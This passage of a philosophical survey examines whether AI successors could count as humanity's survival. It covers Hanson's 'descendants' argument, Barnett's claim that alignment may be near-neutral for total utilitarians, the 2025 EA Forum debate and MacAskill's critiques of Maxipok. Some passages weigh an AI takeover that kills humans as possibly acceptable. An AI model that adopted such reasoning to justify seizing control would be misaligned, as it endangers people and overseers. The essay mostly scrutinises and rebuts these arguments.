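Christiano still preferred aligned AI, because it would let us take our time and hand over to someone else later if that seemed best. This is the option-value argument again, and it has the same weakness, since the option is worth little unless the people who hold it would use it well. He saw an unaligned good successor as at most a fallback if alignment proved too hard. His best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy at the time was which AIs would be good successors. Few people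 had studied it, and although most moral questions can wait until after powerful AI arrives, this one can't if the handover is irreversible.

One participant noticed that a bad successor could be worse than none. On the figures used earlier, if humanity disappears without a successor, other colonisers have an even chance of building something worth +60, so the expected value is +30. An expanding AI that cares about nothing of value would take the space they could have used and leave a value of zero, even though something from Earth had survived.

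### Descendants, literally

Robin Hanson, the economist who predicted an economy of copied minds, argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier one helped cause it. Culture can pass on a resemblance just as genes can, so a novelist whose books influence other novelists has descendants. Technically, so does someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles, although that lineage soon ends.

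Hanson thinks evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He therefore suggests that we should be indulgent towards AIs, which already inherit nearly everything they can from our culture.

Readers of the essay objected that a broad definition can't settle what we should care about. People love particular children and feel attached to humanity because of traits they share with it. Calling a machine a descendant doesn't transfer those feelings, and one reader thought AIs might as well be alien invaders. These readers seem right that the definition leaves the moral question open. Hanson's own criteria also count against some AIs, such as one that killed everyone, because he says the descendants most worth indulging include those that do the least harm to our other descendants.

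If the strong form of the survival-first view adopts his definition, under which anything that inherits our culture continues our lineage, then hardly any AI takeover could end that lineage. Even a machine that had learned everything from human writing and made only paperclips would count as a survivor for as long as it lasted.

Hanson also argues that human values will change even without AI, perhaps as much as they would with it. This argument doesn't depend on what we call a descendant. If each generation kept 99 per cent of its parents' values and replaced the rest at random, less than 1 per cent of ours would remain after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years. A civilisation that lasts a billion years would spend nearly all of that time under values we might find as alien as any machine's. On this view, if people could see the distant future, they would fear it for largely the same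 reasons they fear AI.

The argument shows that someone who worries about alien values in machines should also worry about them in people, but it doesn't show that such values are harmless in either. In a forum debate on the same point, one AI safety researcher said that future humans who found glory only in war and felt a duty to enslave their enemies would seem pretty bad to him. He still expected future humans to be closer to him than an unaligned AI would be, because they would share much more of his background. He also thought that people might soon be able to shape their values more deliberately, so the drift would not have to continue for 500 generations.

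In a series of essays in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI treat it as a hostile "other" simply because it is different. Carlsmith answered that most of them would welcome happy artificial minds. They object to what an AI with the wrong goals might do, such as killing people and taking everything they have, and most of us would object to humans who did that. But he conceded to Hanson that if a small error in an AI's values can ruin the future, as *Value is Fragile* claims, then small differences between human beings might ruin it too, once somebody has enough power to pursue their own values to the limit.

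Carlsmith's concession makes it harder to treat human control as safe by default. But how values change can matter, even between two futures whose values are equally far from ours. Many people now reject slavery because of arguments and experiences that might have persuaded their ancestors. A flaw in an AI's training can change its values without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. Under Mogensen's test of whether we could ratify each step, a very strange human future could therefore count as our survival even if an equally strange machine future did not.

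### An occupied universe

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made the most direct challenge to the usual case for preventing an AI takeover. He pointed out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas an AI able to defeat humanity could probably build one. Bostrom's calculation measures the loss when nobody uses the stars. If machines use them instead, a total utilitarian needs a further reason to think the result worse than a human future, and Barnett thought people rarely gave one.

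The obvious reason is that the machines might not be conscious. Barnett considered this possible but far from certain. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and the last ancestor we share with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is probably not a rare accident. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could imitate.

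Another objection is that the machines might have pointless goals. Barnett replied that a conscious being can enjoy achieving a goal that looks pointless to everyone else. He saw little moral difference between a person's wish for a luxury watch and an AI's wish for a paperclip, if fulfilling either would bring the same satisfaction. He also doubted that AI goals would be so strange, since developers train these systems largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what matters.

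He also did not think that people would manage the universe as total utilitarians would like. Most people prefer to leave nature alone even though wild animals suffer in it. People breed vast numbers of animals, mainly to eat them. Birth rates are falling, and few people say they want to bring as many happy beings into existence as possible. Humans who controlled powerful AI might simply become very rich, and a small, rich population could have less total welfare than a much larger population of poorer machines.

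Barnett concluded that the value of alignment is very unclear to a total utilitarian and could be close to neutral. He still thought human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, and he supported useful work on alignment largely for their sake. But the same concern made him doubtful about delaying AI, because many people would die while waiting for longer lives, as in Bostrom's person-affecting case. He cited a model by the economist Chad Jones in which large gains in income can justify a one-in-three risk of extinction if the value of an extra dollar falls slowly enough as people get richer. If it falls faster, as most economists' standard formulas assume, the model supports much more caution, unless AI also makes people live longer.

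Barnett therefore suspected that the usual case for delay rests on a wish to preserve the human species for its own sake. Someone with that wish might accept delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die earlier as a result.

### Welfare made on purpose

A critic who works on AI safety thought Barnett had mostly focused on the wrong source of value. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, he expected deliberate efforts to create good lives to matter far more than side effects, including any welfare that arises from ordinary work.

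Suppose again that deliberate effort yields 1,000 units of welfare per unit of resources (here computing power), and that running ordinary workers yields 1. A civilisation that devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to lives created on purpose produces

0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1 = 50.95

units of welfare per unit of computing power. A civilisation of conscious, contented machines that devotes none of it to them produces 1. Replacing the first civilisation with the second would lose about 98 per cent of the value, although the machines would enjoy their lives.

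The critic thought humans had a reasonable chance of reaching 5 per cent or more. Some people already want to do as much good as possible, and the richest give away large sums for purposes they call altruistic. Altruists might also be able to buy computing power cheaply if most people compete for status by buying rare things instead, such as land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. He also expected thoughtful humans who reflected for a very long time to end up closer to his own views than AIs would. Two agents who wanted to create good experiences might still disagree about what makes an experience good, and he thought one could easily judge the other's efforts a hundred times less valuable than its own.

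Barnett replied that this underrates ordinary consumption. If an AI gives itself an intensely happy life for selfish reasons, that happiness counts for as much as if someone else had created it out of kindness. The critic agreed but thought selfishness would produce much less happiness. Ten billion selfish people can enjoy only ten billion lives, however rich they are, whereas someone who wants more happy beings can keep creating them. There might be far more selfish AIs than that, though the critic suspected that present training methods produce systems that want to bring about certain outcomes and care little about their own experiences.

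The researcher who had worried about future warriors made a more general argument with a simple model. In it, a million value systems use human moral concepts, and living humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans keep the future, each of those thousand gets an equal share, so yours gets a thousandth. If the future instead goes to AIs that hold a thousand systems drawn at random from the million, yours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included and getting a thousandth, so its expected share falls to a millionth.

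This would be true of almost any values, provided that the draw is random. Barnett thought it wouldn't be, because creating good experiences is a fairly simple aim that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at. If there were an even chance that the AIs' thousand value systems included yours, your expected share would be one two-thousandth, half your share under human control. The researcher answered that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others, and that nobody knows whether AIs will do either.

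Barnett replied that AIs might care less than humans about creating welfare, or might care more, and that we should suspend judgement until better evidence appears. That seems too quick, because we have direct evidence that humans are conscious and that some of them want to make the future good, but only indirect evidence on either point for future AIs. The lack of evidence is no reason to assume that the good and bad possibilities exactly balance, though it also doesn't show that AIs would do worse.

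### How much a takeover would lose

On a scale where a good human-led future is worth 100 and extinction with no successor is worth 0, the expected value of replacement by artificial successors is the chance that they are conscious multiplied by the value of their future if they are. This assumes that a future without consciousness is worth nothing.

| Chance that successors are conscious | Value of their future if they are | Expected value | Change from a good human-led future |
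|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | −90% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| 90% | −20 | −18 | −118% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | +50% |

In the first case, a takeover is nearly as bad as an asteroid that kills everyone. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control adds 0.9, and moving it from extinction adds 1. In the second case, the shift from takeover adds only 0.1, a tenth as much as the shift from extinction, and it makes sense to count the machines as survivors. The organisers of the 2025 forum debate did so, but only for conscious successors with good lives.

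The value assigned to a conscious future matters more here than the probability of consciousness. In the first case, raising that probability from 50 per cent to certainty would double the expected value to 20, while raising the value of the conscious future from 20 to 100 would multiply the expected value by five, to 50. If deliberately created welfare dominates the total, the value of that future depends mostly on the successors' goals. In the third case, the successors are probably conscious but create more suffering than happiness, so extinction would be better.

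The comparison also favors humanity by assuming a *good* human-led future. If an average human-led future were worth only 30, replacement would be an improvement in the second case and still a loss of two-thirds in the first. For Barnett to be right that alignment is roughly neutral, the AI future only has to be about as good as the human future we should expect, and a total utilitarian may not expect that future to be very good.

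His doubts about delay are harder to defend on total utilitarian grounds. Suppose a colonised supercluster would last a billion years, as in Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety. A century's delay would then lose one ten-millionth of the future's value. If the delay lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point, it is worthwhile if a takeover would lose more than 0.001 per cent of that value. Even in the second case, the loss is ten thousand times that. So a total utilitarian should reject such a delay only if takeover would lose almost nothing or be an improvement, or if the delay wouldn't make AI safer.

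The result is different for someone who cares most about people now alive. In an informal exchange, Barnett gave rough figures based on his own values, which he said he hadn't thought about much. He valued aligned AI tomorrow at 100, aligned AI in a century at 50 and unaligned AI tomorrow at 15. On those figures, a century's delay that guaranteed alignment would be worthwhile only if the chance of unaligned AI tomorrow were above about 59 per cent. The gap between 100 and 15 also shows that he wasn't indifferent to whether the AI we build is aligned.

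### Keeping a place for people

Some philosophers accept that machines might have better lives than ours but deny that we should give them everything. Frank Hong starts from Shiller's problem that if AIs can get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, total utilitarianism implies that they should get all the resources. Hong argues that the other standard welfare-based theories imply this too, and he proposes a new theory, group prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Hong applies a similar idea to groups, so that humanity has a claim to resources even if machines would use them more efficiently.

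A simple version would add up the square roots of each group's total welfare. If there are 100 units of resources, each unit might produce 10 units of welfare when given to AIs and 1 when given to humans. Giving everything to the AIs scores √1,000, or about 31.6. Giving them 91 units and humans 9 scores √910 + √9, or about 33.2, which is roughly the highest possible score. Humanity survives under this split, but total welfare falls from 1,000 to 919.

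Under this rule, humanity's share shrinks as machines become more efficient at producing welfare. If they produced a million times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, humans would get about a millionth of the resources. That could still be plenty, since a millionth of the 10¹³ stars in the supercluster Bostrom considers is ten million stars.

Such a rule has to say what counts as a group. If the AIs in the first example divided into a thousand equally efficient kinds, and each kind counted separately, humanity's best share would fall from about 9 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Humans could do the same by counting every nation as a group. It is hard to see why sorting individuals into kinds should affect how much anyone deserves, unless kinds matter for their own sake.

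Panickssery defends a preference for one's own kind more directly. On this view, people who want humans to inherit the future don't need to show that humans would produce more welfare, just as parents don't need to show that their children are happier than other people's to justify feeding them. One of Barnett's critics similarly said he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and was content to treat that preference as one of his values.

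Barnett calls this speciesism, an arbitrary preference for members of one's own species. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they still sound fair. The test works well against people who claim to be impartial but judge outcomes by whether humans stay in control, and less well against those who admit to being partial, because nearly everyone accepts some partiality, at least towards friends and family. Most people also put limits on it. Loving your own children doesn't entitle you to mistreat other people's, and preferring humans wouldn't entitle us to make artificial minds suffer for our convenience.

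Like Cohen's conservatism, partiality gives a reason to protect people, or minds much like theirs, but it lends little support to the cosmic calculation that the survival-first view began with. Someone with this partiality could see a universe with 10⁵² happy machines and no humans as a defeat, and be satisfied with a few billion people living well on one planet while machines had the rest of the universe.

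## Survival against flourishing, 2025–2026

In the Effective Altruism Forum's debate of March 2025, users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extra effort does more good by preventing our extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive (*Announcing*). A footnote defined "our" to cover all Earth-originating intelligent life, so a user's vote could depend on whether artificial minds count as our survivors.

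This footnote makes the votes a poor measure of how many people put survival first. One voter thought the danger from AI deserved the most attention, but disagreed with the statement because he didn't expect an AI takeover to end all intelligent life. Another ignored the footnote, thinking it changed the ordinary meaning of the question, and agreed fairly strongly.

### What counted as extinction

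On the first day of the vote, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) opened a written discussion between the forum's users and five guests, including the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote some of the Better Futures essays with MacAskill, put the chance of extinction this century, as the footnote defined it, at much less than 1 per cent. He struggled to think of an AI-caused disaster that the AI itself would not survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, put the chance at about 90 per cent without such a halt. He expected AI to wipe out all biological life and doubted that the AI would count as life or matter morally.

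MacAskill estimated a 1 to 5 per cent chance of a disaster this century that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species on Earth ever develops advanced technology again. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger. It would probably spare most other species, but he doubted any of them would evolve a technological culture like ours.

Much of this disagreement comes from how we define a survivor. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills every human this century and a 2 per cent chance that a pandemic does. The risk of human extinction is then 12 per cent. If another intelligent species has an even chance of replacing us after the pandemic, the pandemic adds only 1 percentage point to the risk of losing all Earth-originating intelligent life. AI adds nothing if every AI counts as a survivor, and 10 points if none does. Tremlett thought that only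 AIs with moral value should count, and MacAskill put the chance that a takeover would leave many conscious AIs at 80 per cent or more. If those AIs count and the chance is 80 per cent, AI adds 2 points. The total risk is therefore 1, 3 or 11 per cent, depending on which AIs count as survivors.

MacAskill pointed out that, under the debate's definition, most work on AI safety counts as improving the futures in which we survive. He suggested asking people to choose between four aims instead: making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, making human control of that future more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. Someone who wants to stop an AI takeover could then say so without deciding whether the takeover would count as extinction.

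### The case for preventing extinction first

Mogensen based his argument for survival on how long the results last. Extinction is permanent, and survival will be close to permanent too if the risk of extinction declines after the next few centuries. Changes to values and institutions seem much more likely to fade, unless something locks them in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future therefore depended on lock-in happening soon.

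MacAskill largely accepted this. He thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, especially extinction of all intelligent life. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

Another argument was that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. One symposium participant observed that this makes preventing extinction easier, because the work has more allies, but also leaves efforts to improve values more neglected. MacAskill thought the neglect mattered more. The United States government values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, removing a 0.1 per cent risk of dying is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion for the whole country. MacAskill didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he thought the figure showed how much demand for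 safety could appear once people believed in the danger. He saw no similar demand for making good use of distant galaxies.

Several people doubted that this figure means much. Tremlett said officials use it to choose between small safety measures, and it makes little sense outside that purpose. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), an index of that week's posts, lists a separate post criticising the figure. The weaker claim, that people care more about staying alive than about the distant future, hardly depends on a dollar value. But people also care about some things that would improve the future, such as democracy, so not every way of improving the future is neglected.

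Some voters also argued for modesty. One said that visions of the future he would have had no objection to a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, so he was uncomfortable doing more than ensuring there is a future. A critic answered that if we distrust everyone's values this much, we have little reason to expect the future to be good, and so little reason to preserve it. Tyler John, a grantmaker and one of Tremlett's guests, agreed that attempts to change the long-term future are roughly grabs for power by people with particular values, although he favoured some of these attempts.

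MacAskill answers this worry with viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards an excellent future without having decided in advance what that is. It would probably have very little existential risk, many competing moral views, and careful ways of making big decisions. Viatopia fits the argument for modesty better than survival alone does, because a permanent dictatorship ensures survival but leaves later generations no chance to correct its mistakes.

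Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, gave a reason to improve the future that doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. He thought that creating people doesn't benefit them, but that if they will exist, their lives should go well. On this view, preventing extinction would save only the billions of people who would otherwise die in it, while improving the future could help far more people. MacAskill objected that our actions also change who will exist, so no particular future person gains. St Jules replied that on some person-affecting views it can still be better for a happier person to exist instead of a less happy one, even if creating neither would be just as good.

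### Two points against seventy-two

The Better Futures series, which MacAskill and Forethought published in August 2025, compares how much room there is to improve survival and the value of the future. Let S be the chance of survival and F the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. In MacAskill's example, S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so the expected value is 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would add

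(1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02,

or 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72,

or 72 points. Raising F from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk. (The remaining 18 points would require both perfect survival and a perfect future.)

In *Supplement*, a technical companion to the series that he reposted on the forum, MacAskill (2026) gives the range of estimates he considers reasonable. The table includes these estimates, and its last row adds a case far more pessimistic about survival.

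| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Points added by certain survival | Points added by the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 50% | 45 | 5 | 0.1 |

Perfecting the future adds more than perfecting survival whenever F is lower than S, so someone who thinks we will probably die out could still see more room for improvement in F. John gave an example with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a best future 1,000 times as good as the one we should expect if we survive. If that ordinary future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.1. Certain survival would raise it to 1, while securing the best future without reducing the extinction risk would raise it to 100. John concluded that survival work should come first only if it is at least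 ten times as tractable, but on his figures it would need to be more than a hundred times as tractable.

Colbourn answered that it probably was. He thought the best future would require controlling a superintelligent AI, which nobody has shown to be possible, and he doubted that there would be time for anything else. A larger gap means there is more to gain, but his reply shows that the model leaves out how much of the gap an extra year of work would close.

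MacAskill also argues that survival work is worth less than these figures suggest, because worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. The economist Philip Trammell had discussed the question of which worlds get saved in 2018. Suppose our world has an even chance of being well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The averages are the same as before, an F of 10 per cent and a risk of 20 per cent. But if we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to

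0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95 per cent.

The future we save is then worth only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one, so removing all the risk adds 0.38 percentage points instead of 2.

This is a good reason to value survival work less when the danger comes from human failings such as war or recklessness. It doesn't apply to an asteroid, since even a well-run world could be in its path. MacAskill also notes an opposite case, in which computers can do far more with the same hardware than we now realize. AI may then become dangerous sooner, but survivors could also build a better future.

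### Why expect only a tenth of what is possible?

The figure of 10 per cent comes from the claims that a near-best future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to aim for it. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who now works for Forethought, points out that no society so far has come close to the best it could have been. For most of history people owned slaves, and today we keep vast numbers of animals in terrible conditions.

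A future civilisation could avoid these wrongs and still make a mistake that loses most of the possible value. It might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life good, or leave nearly all the stars unused when it could create happy people there. Superintelligent advisers might warn against such mistakes, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that anyone would listen, since nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. He puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten.

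To compare this with the danger of extinction, he supposes that other surviving futures are worth 1 per cent as much as a near-best one. The average surviving future is then worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

A 10 per cent risk of extinction loses a tenth of that, or 0.0109. Lowering the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points would lose the same amount (he gives 1.9). Nearly all the value in this example comes from the near-best future, so a small change in its chance matters a great deal.

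The example depends on ordinary good futures being worth so little. MacAskill discussed this in Tremlett's symposium by imagining a wonderful society that stays in our solar system for five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, this society achieves almost none of the value it could have. We should then give up the certainty of this society for a slightly better than one in 10²² chance of filling all those stars with equally good ones, even though the gamble would almost certainly end in extinction. MacAskill found that hard to believe, and he also saw a problem in preferring a 10 per cent chance of a society 20 times as large.

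MacAskill thought that if value has an upper limit based on common sense, a wonderful society in one solar system would already achieve more than half of the possible value. F could then be much higher than 10 per cent, if survivors usually build such a society. But he thought that views with such a limit had serious problems too, and he had no theory he was happy with. The low estimate of F therefore depends partly on a theory of value that its best-known defender finds hard to accept.

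John went much further than MacAskill. He expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve about 0.0001 per cent of all possible value, because it would use the stars for things people like rather than for whatever matters most. MacAskill asked whether John would really prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of a universe arranged to his own taste to a universe arranged to MacAskill's. John replied that he might have to value his own judgement vastly more than MacAskill's.

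But when MacAskill pressed him about uncertainty, John gave a 1 in 30 chance that people who broadly share his moral outlook would come to agree on the details, and supposed that a twentieth of the elite would then hold that view. On average, people with that view would control 1/600 of all resources, more than a thousand times his original estimate. A small chance that others will reach the same conclusions can greatly change an estimate as low as his. In practice, John spent more of his own resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because he didn't want to die in his thirties.

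### Whether the future can be improved on purpose

MacAskill says that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because the work is too hard. A company or a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, or pay for research on controlling AI, without waiting for others to agree, but better rules for AI rights or the settlement of space usually require laws, and often international agreements. People who would benefit from the present arrangements may resist such laws. Early work on distant problems may also prove irrelevant, or come too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

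He is encouraged by the history of AI safety. Ten years ago hardly any organisations worked on it, and he doubted they could achieve much. Researchers then found more promising approaches, and new organisations gave people somewhere to work. He thinks research into better futures could develop similarly, starting with problems that already exist. For example, disputes about mining asteroids could set precedents for dividing up the stars.

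AI safety shows that a field that seems hopeless can improve. It doesn't show how often this happens, because fields that stayed hopeless are easier to forget. The field's growth shows that researchers found ways to study the problem, but not that they have solved it. One voter in the 2025 debate asked for an example of a project from 20 years earlier that had aimed to improve the future and still mattered. This is a fair test of whether such work lasts, although the voter exempted efforts to prevent a single disaster.

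MacAskill estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. He also estimates that the scale of the problem is about 100 times greater, which seems to make flourishing much the better choice. He concludes only that the two are roughly comparable, which is sensible when each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the ratio of scale is 36 and flourishing is ten times as neglected, it remains the better choice unless it is more than 360 times less tractable. If the ratio is only 1.9, with the same neglectedness, the limit is 19, well within the range he considers plausible.

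It is hard to know what helps in either kind of work. A reader of the series argued that improving the future is more reliably good than survival, because survival might lead to a terrible future. Another answered that particular improvements can go wrong too. For example, giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber humans and take control. MacAskill accepted that any particular project might be unreliable.

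### What Maxipok requires

In January 2026 MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued in *Against Maxipok*, a short version of *Beyond Existential Risk*, that following Bostrom's rule could sometimes do harm. Their main example is a strong world government. Its extra safety adds 1 point to the expected value of the future, but its lower quality takes away 5.

With the government, humanity is certain to survive this danger and the future is worth 95. Without it, the future is worth 100 multiplied by the chance of survival. The government is worth having if the risk it removes is greater than 5 per cent. The result also depends on how long its faults last. MacAskill and Assadi suppose that it makes civilisation permanently worse. If it reduced value by 5 per cent for only the first tenth of the future, and that tenth held a tenth of the total value, the loss would be 0.5 points and the government would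 be worth having.

One reader of the summary objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. We could slow down AI, or press on in the hope of controlling it before someone less careful builds a dangerous version, and it isn't clear which is safer. This is a serious problem for anyone who follows Maxipok, but it isn't a reason to prioritise improving the future instead, because the speed of AI development would also affect who gains power and which values last.

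*Beyond Existential Risk* restates Maxipok more loosely. In the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible improvement might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible gain from reducing existential risk. The case for this rule rests on Dichotomy, the premise that nearly all futures have a value close to either zero or some high level. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this premise.

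### Do good futures cluster together?

Perhaps any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom suggested this to Beckstead in 2013. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this process to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough and lets everything else escape. On this view, a civilisation that could reach 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to reach 90 per cent.

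Great wealth might have this effect even if most people are only slightly altruistic. Suppose someone gets 200√x units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves, and y units from spending y on what they think is right. They will spend their first 10,000 on themselves and the rest on what they think is right, because beyond 10,000 spending more on themselves adds less satisfaction. Someone with 20,000 would therefore spend half of it on what they think is right, and someone with ten million would spend 99.9 per cent.

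MacAskill and Assadi reply that no amount of wealth can satisfy some selfish desires. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many stars as possible. If many people want to be the richest person alive, their competition can use up any amount of wealth. People who give nearly everything to a cause may also choose a bad one, such as building endless temples to a god. The argument from wealth gives a reason to expect that people will be more likely to act on their moral beliefs, but not that those beliefs will be true.

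Participants in Tremlett's symposium also disagreed about whether beliefs would converge. One expected people to condemn factory farming once alternatives made it unnecessary, and thought better education and reasoning would settle many other disputes. St Jules expected wide agreement that needless suffering is bad, but continuing disagreement about population ethics, nature and which beings are conscious. Tremlett worried that the ideas most likely to take over the world are those that require followers to reject all others and recruit converts. People could therefore all come to agree on a bad conclusion.

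Another reason to expect two clusters is that value may have an upper limit. If it does, a wide range of happy civilisations might come close to the limit, and avoiding catastrophe would achieve nearly all the value possible. This requires a limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach, but not so low that we have nearly reached it already. A limit also has the odd consequence that our choices could depend on how much happiness existed in ancient Egypt or exists on distant planets. If the universe already contains a vast amount, anything we add is small by comparison, and over so small a range value rises almost in proportion to the amount added. Doubling what we add would then nearly double its value, so the limit would make little difference to what we should do.

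MacAskill and Assadi's most forceful objection is that a limit on how bad the future can be is much harder to believe in than a limit on how good it can be. Suppose that a solar system of extreme misery is about as bad as the best possible future is good. Misery around all 10²² stars we could reach would then be 10²² times as bad. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a universe would carry an expected harm 10¹³ times as large as the value of the best possible future. An upper limit on value without a lower one therefore supports extinction, not Maxipok.

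Someone could escape this conclusion by also limiting how bad things can be. Mogensen mentioned in the symposium that the axioms of expected utility theory, when extended naturally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require value to be bounded. Anyone who accepts a limit for that reason would have to accept it in both directions. They would avoid the case for extinction but would have to say that making an enormous hell ten times larger hardly makes it worse.

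The remaining reason for Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources might be far better than anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If valorium is at least a thousand times as good as the average of other likely good uses, a civilisation that makes it has an enormously good future, and any other civilisation's future is close to worthless by comparison.

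Human experience provides a little evidence about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In a survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimuli, and pleasure may too. In informal polls by MacAskill and Assadi, people generally would not accept an even chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the greatest possible happiness, though they may simply not have wanted to die. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best moments they have known with three days of the greatest possible happiness followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. They think the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly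 worse. That suggests we don't consider the greatest happiness a thousand times better than those best moments, though we may be unable to imagine it.

MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, partly because humans didn't evolve to be happy and other minds might feel far more happiness. They also warn against inferring that nearly every *likely* use of matter is worthless from the claim that nearly every *possible* use is. For example, almost every possible arrangement of metal fails to make a working car, but carmakers still produce working cars.

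### Dividing the stars and dividing our confidence

Even if valorium is that much better, the future could achieve part of its potential, because different groups might control different parts of space and want different things. If those who make valorium hold 10 per cent of the resources, the future achieves about 10 per cent of its potential. Increasing their share to 11 per cent would improve the future without preventing anything that Bostrom would call a catastrophe. This seems to be the strongest objection to Dichotomy, since it requires only that no single group controls everything.

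MacAskill and Assadi also argue that we shouldn't be confident in any theory that creates two clusters. If we average such a theory with others that allow middling futures, the result will usually include middling futures. But this depends on how we compare value between theories. Suppose we think two theories are equally likely. Both value an ordinary future at 50, but one values the best future at 100 and the other at 100,000. On average, an ordinary future is worth 50 and the best is worth 50,050, so an ordinary future achieves about 0.1 per cent of what is possible, and the clusters remain.

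Now suppose we rescale the theories so that both give the best future a value of 100. The ordinary future is then worth 50 on one and 0.05 on the other, which averages to about 25 per cent of the best, so the clusters disappear. MacAskill and Assadi see no agreed way to choose between such methods. They add that if we use the same units for both theories, an even more extreme theory, on which the best future is worth a hundred million, would dominate the average unless we considered it extremely unlikely. Uncertainty is therefore a reason not to be strongly confident in Dichotomy, but we can't conclude from it that middling futures are important without some method of comparing theories.

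### If everything but extinction fades

Maxipok could also be right for the reason Mogensen gave. If the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually, only extinction makes a lasting difference. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence scepticism, and argues that it supports a narrower rule, Max-PS, rather than Maxipok. Max-PS tells us to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

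Max-PS is closer than Maxipok to the strong form of the survival-first view because it gives no priority to preventing tyranny or a valueless AI takeover unless they threaten survival. An AI that killed every human would still be part of a civilisation that humans started, and if values always fade, any flaws in its original aims would fade too. Someone who follows Max-PS should therefore work on dangers that could leave no civilisation at all, rather than on AI alignment, which Ord considers the highest priority.

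Many people who put survival first would reject this result, since they see a hostile AI as the main threat. They could count only conscious successors as survivors, as Tremlett wanted. That would make it important to prevent a takeover by unconscious machines, but not to make conscious machines kind. To prioritize both, they need to believe that an AI's values could last. But if an AI's values can last, the values of people who keep control of AI might last too.

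MacAskill and Assadi think lasting effects are likely because new technology could prevent the usual causes of change. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI that enforces a constitution could make exact copies of itself and check them against stored backups for as long as the civilisation lasts. Space settlement could also make early divisions of territory permanent, because even a much stronger rival might be unable to take a star system from the group that settled it first. The distances between stars are vast, and defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wants.

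Earlier events could matter by affecting who has power when this happens. A dictator who secures ten years in office might use them to gain another twenty, and then obtain an AI that keeps the regime in place forever. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill compared this to billiards, where one ball strikes another, which then hits the target. But a small error in the first shot can send the last ball far off target, and an event can similarly have permanent effects that nobody could have planned.

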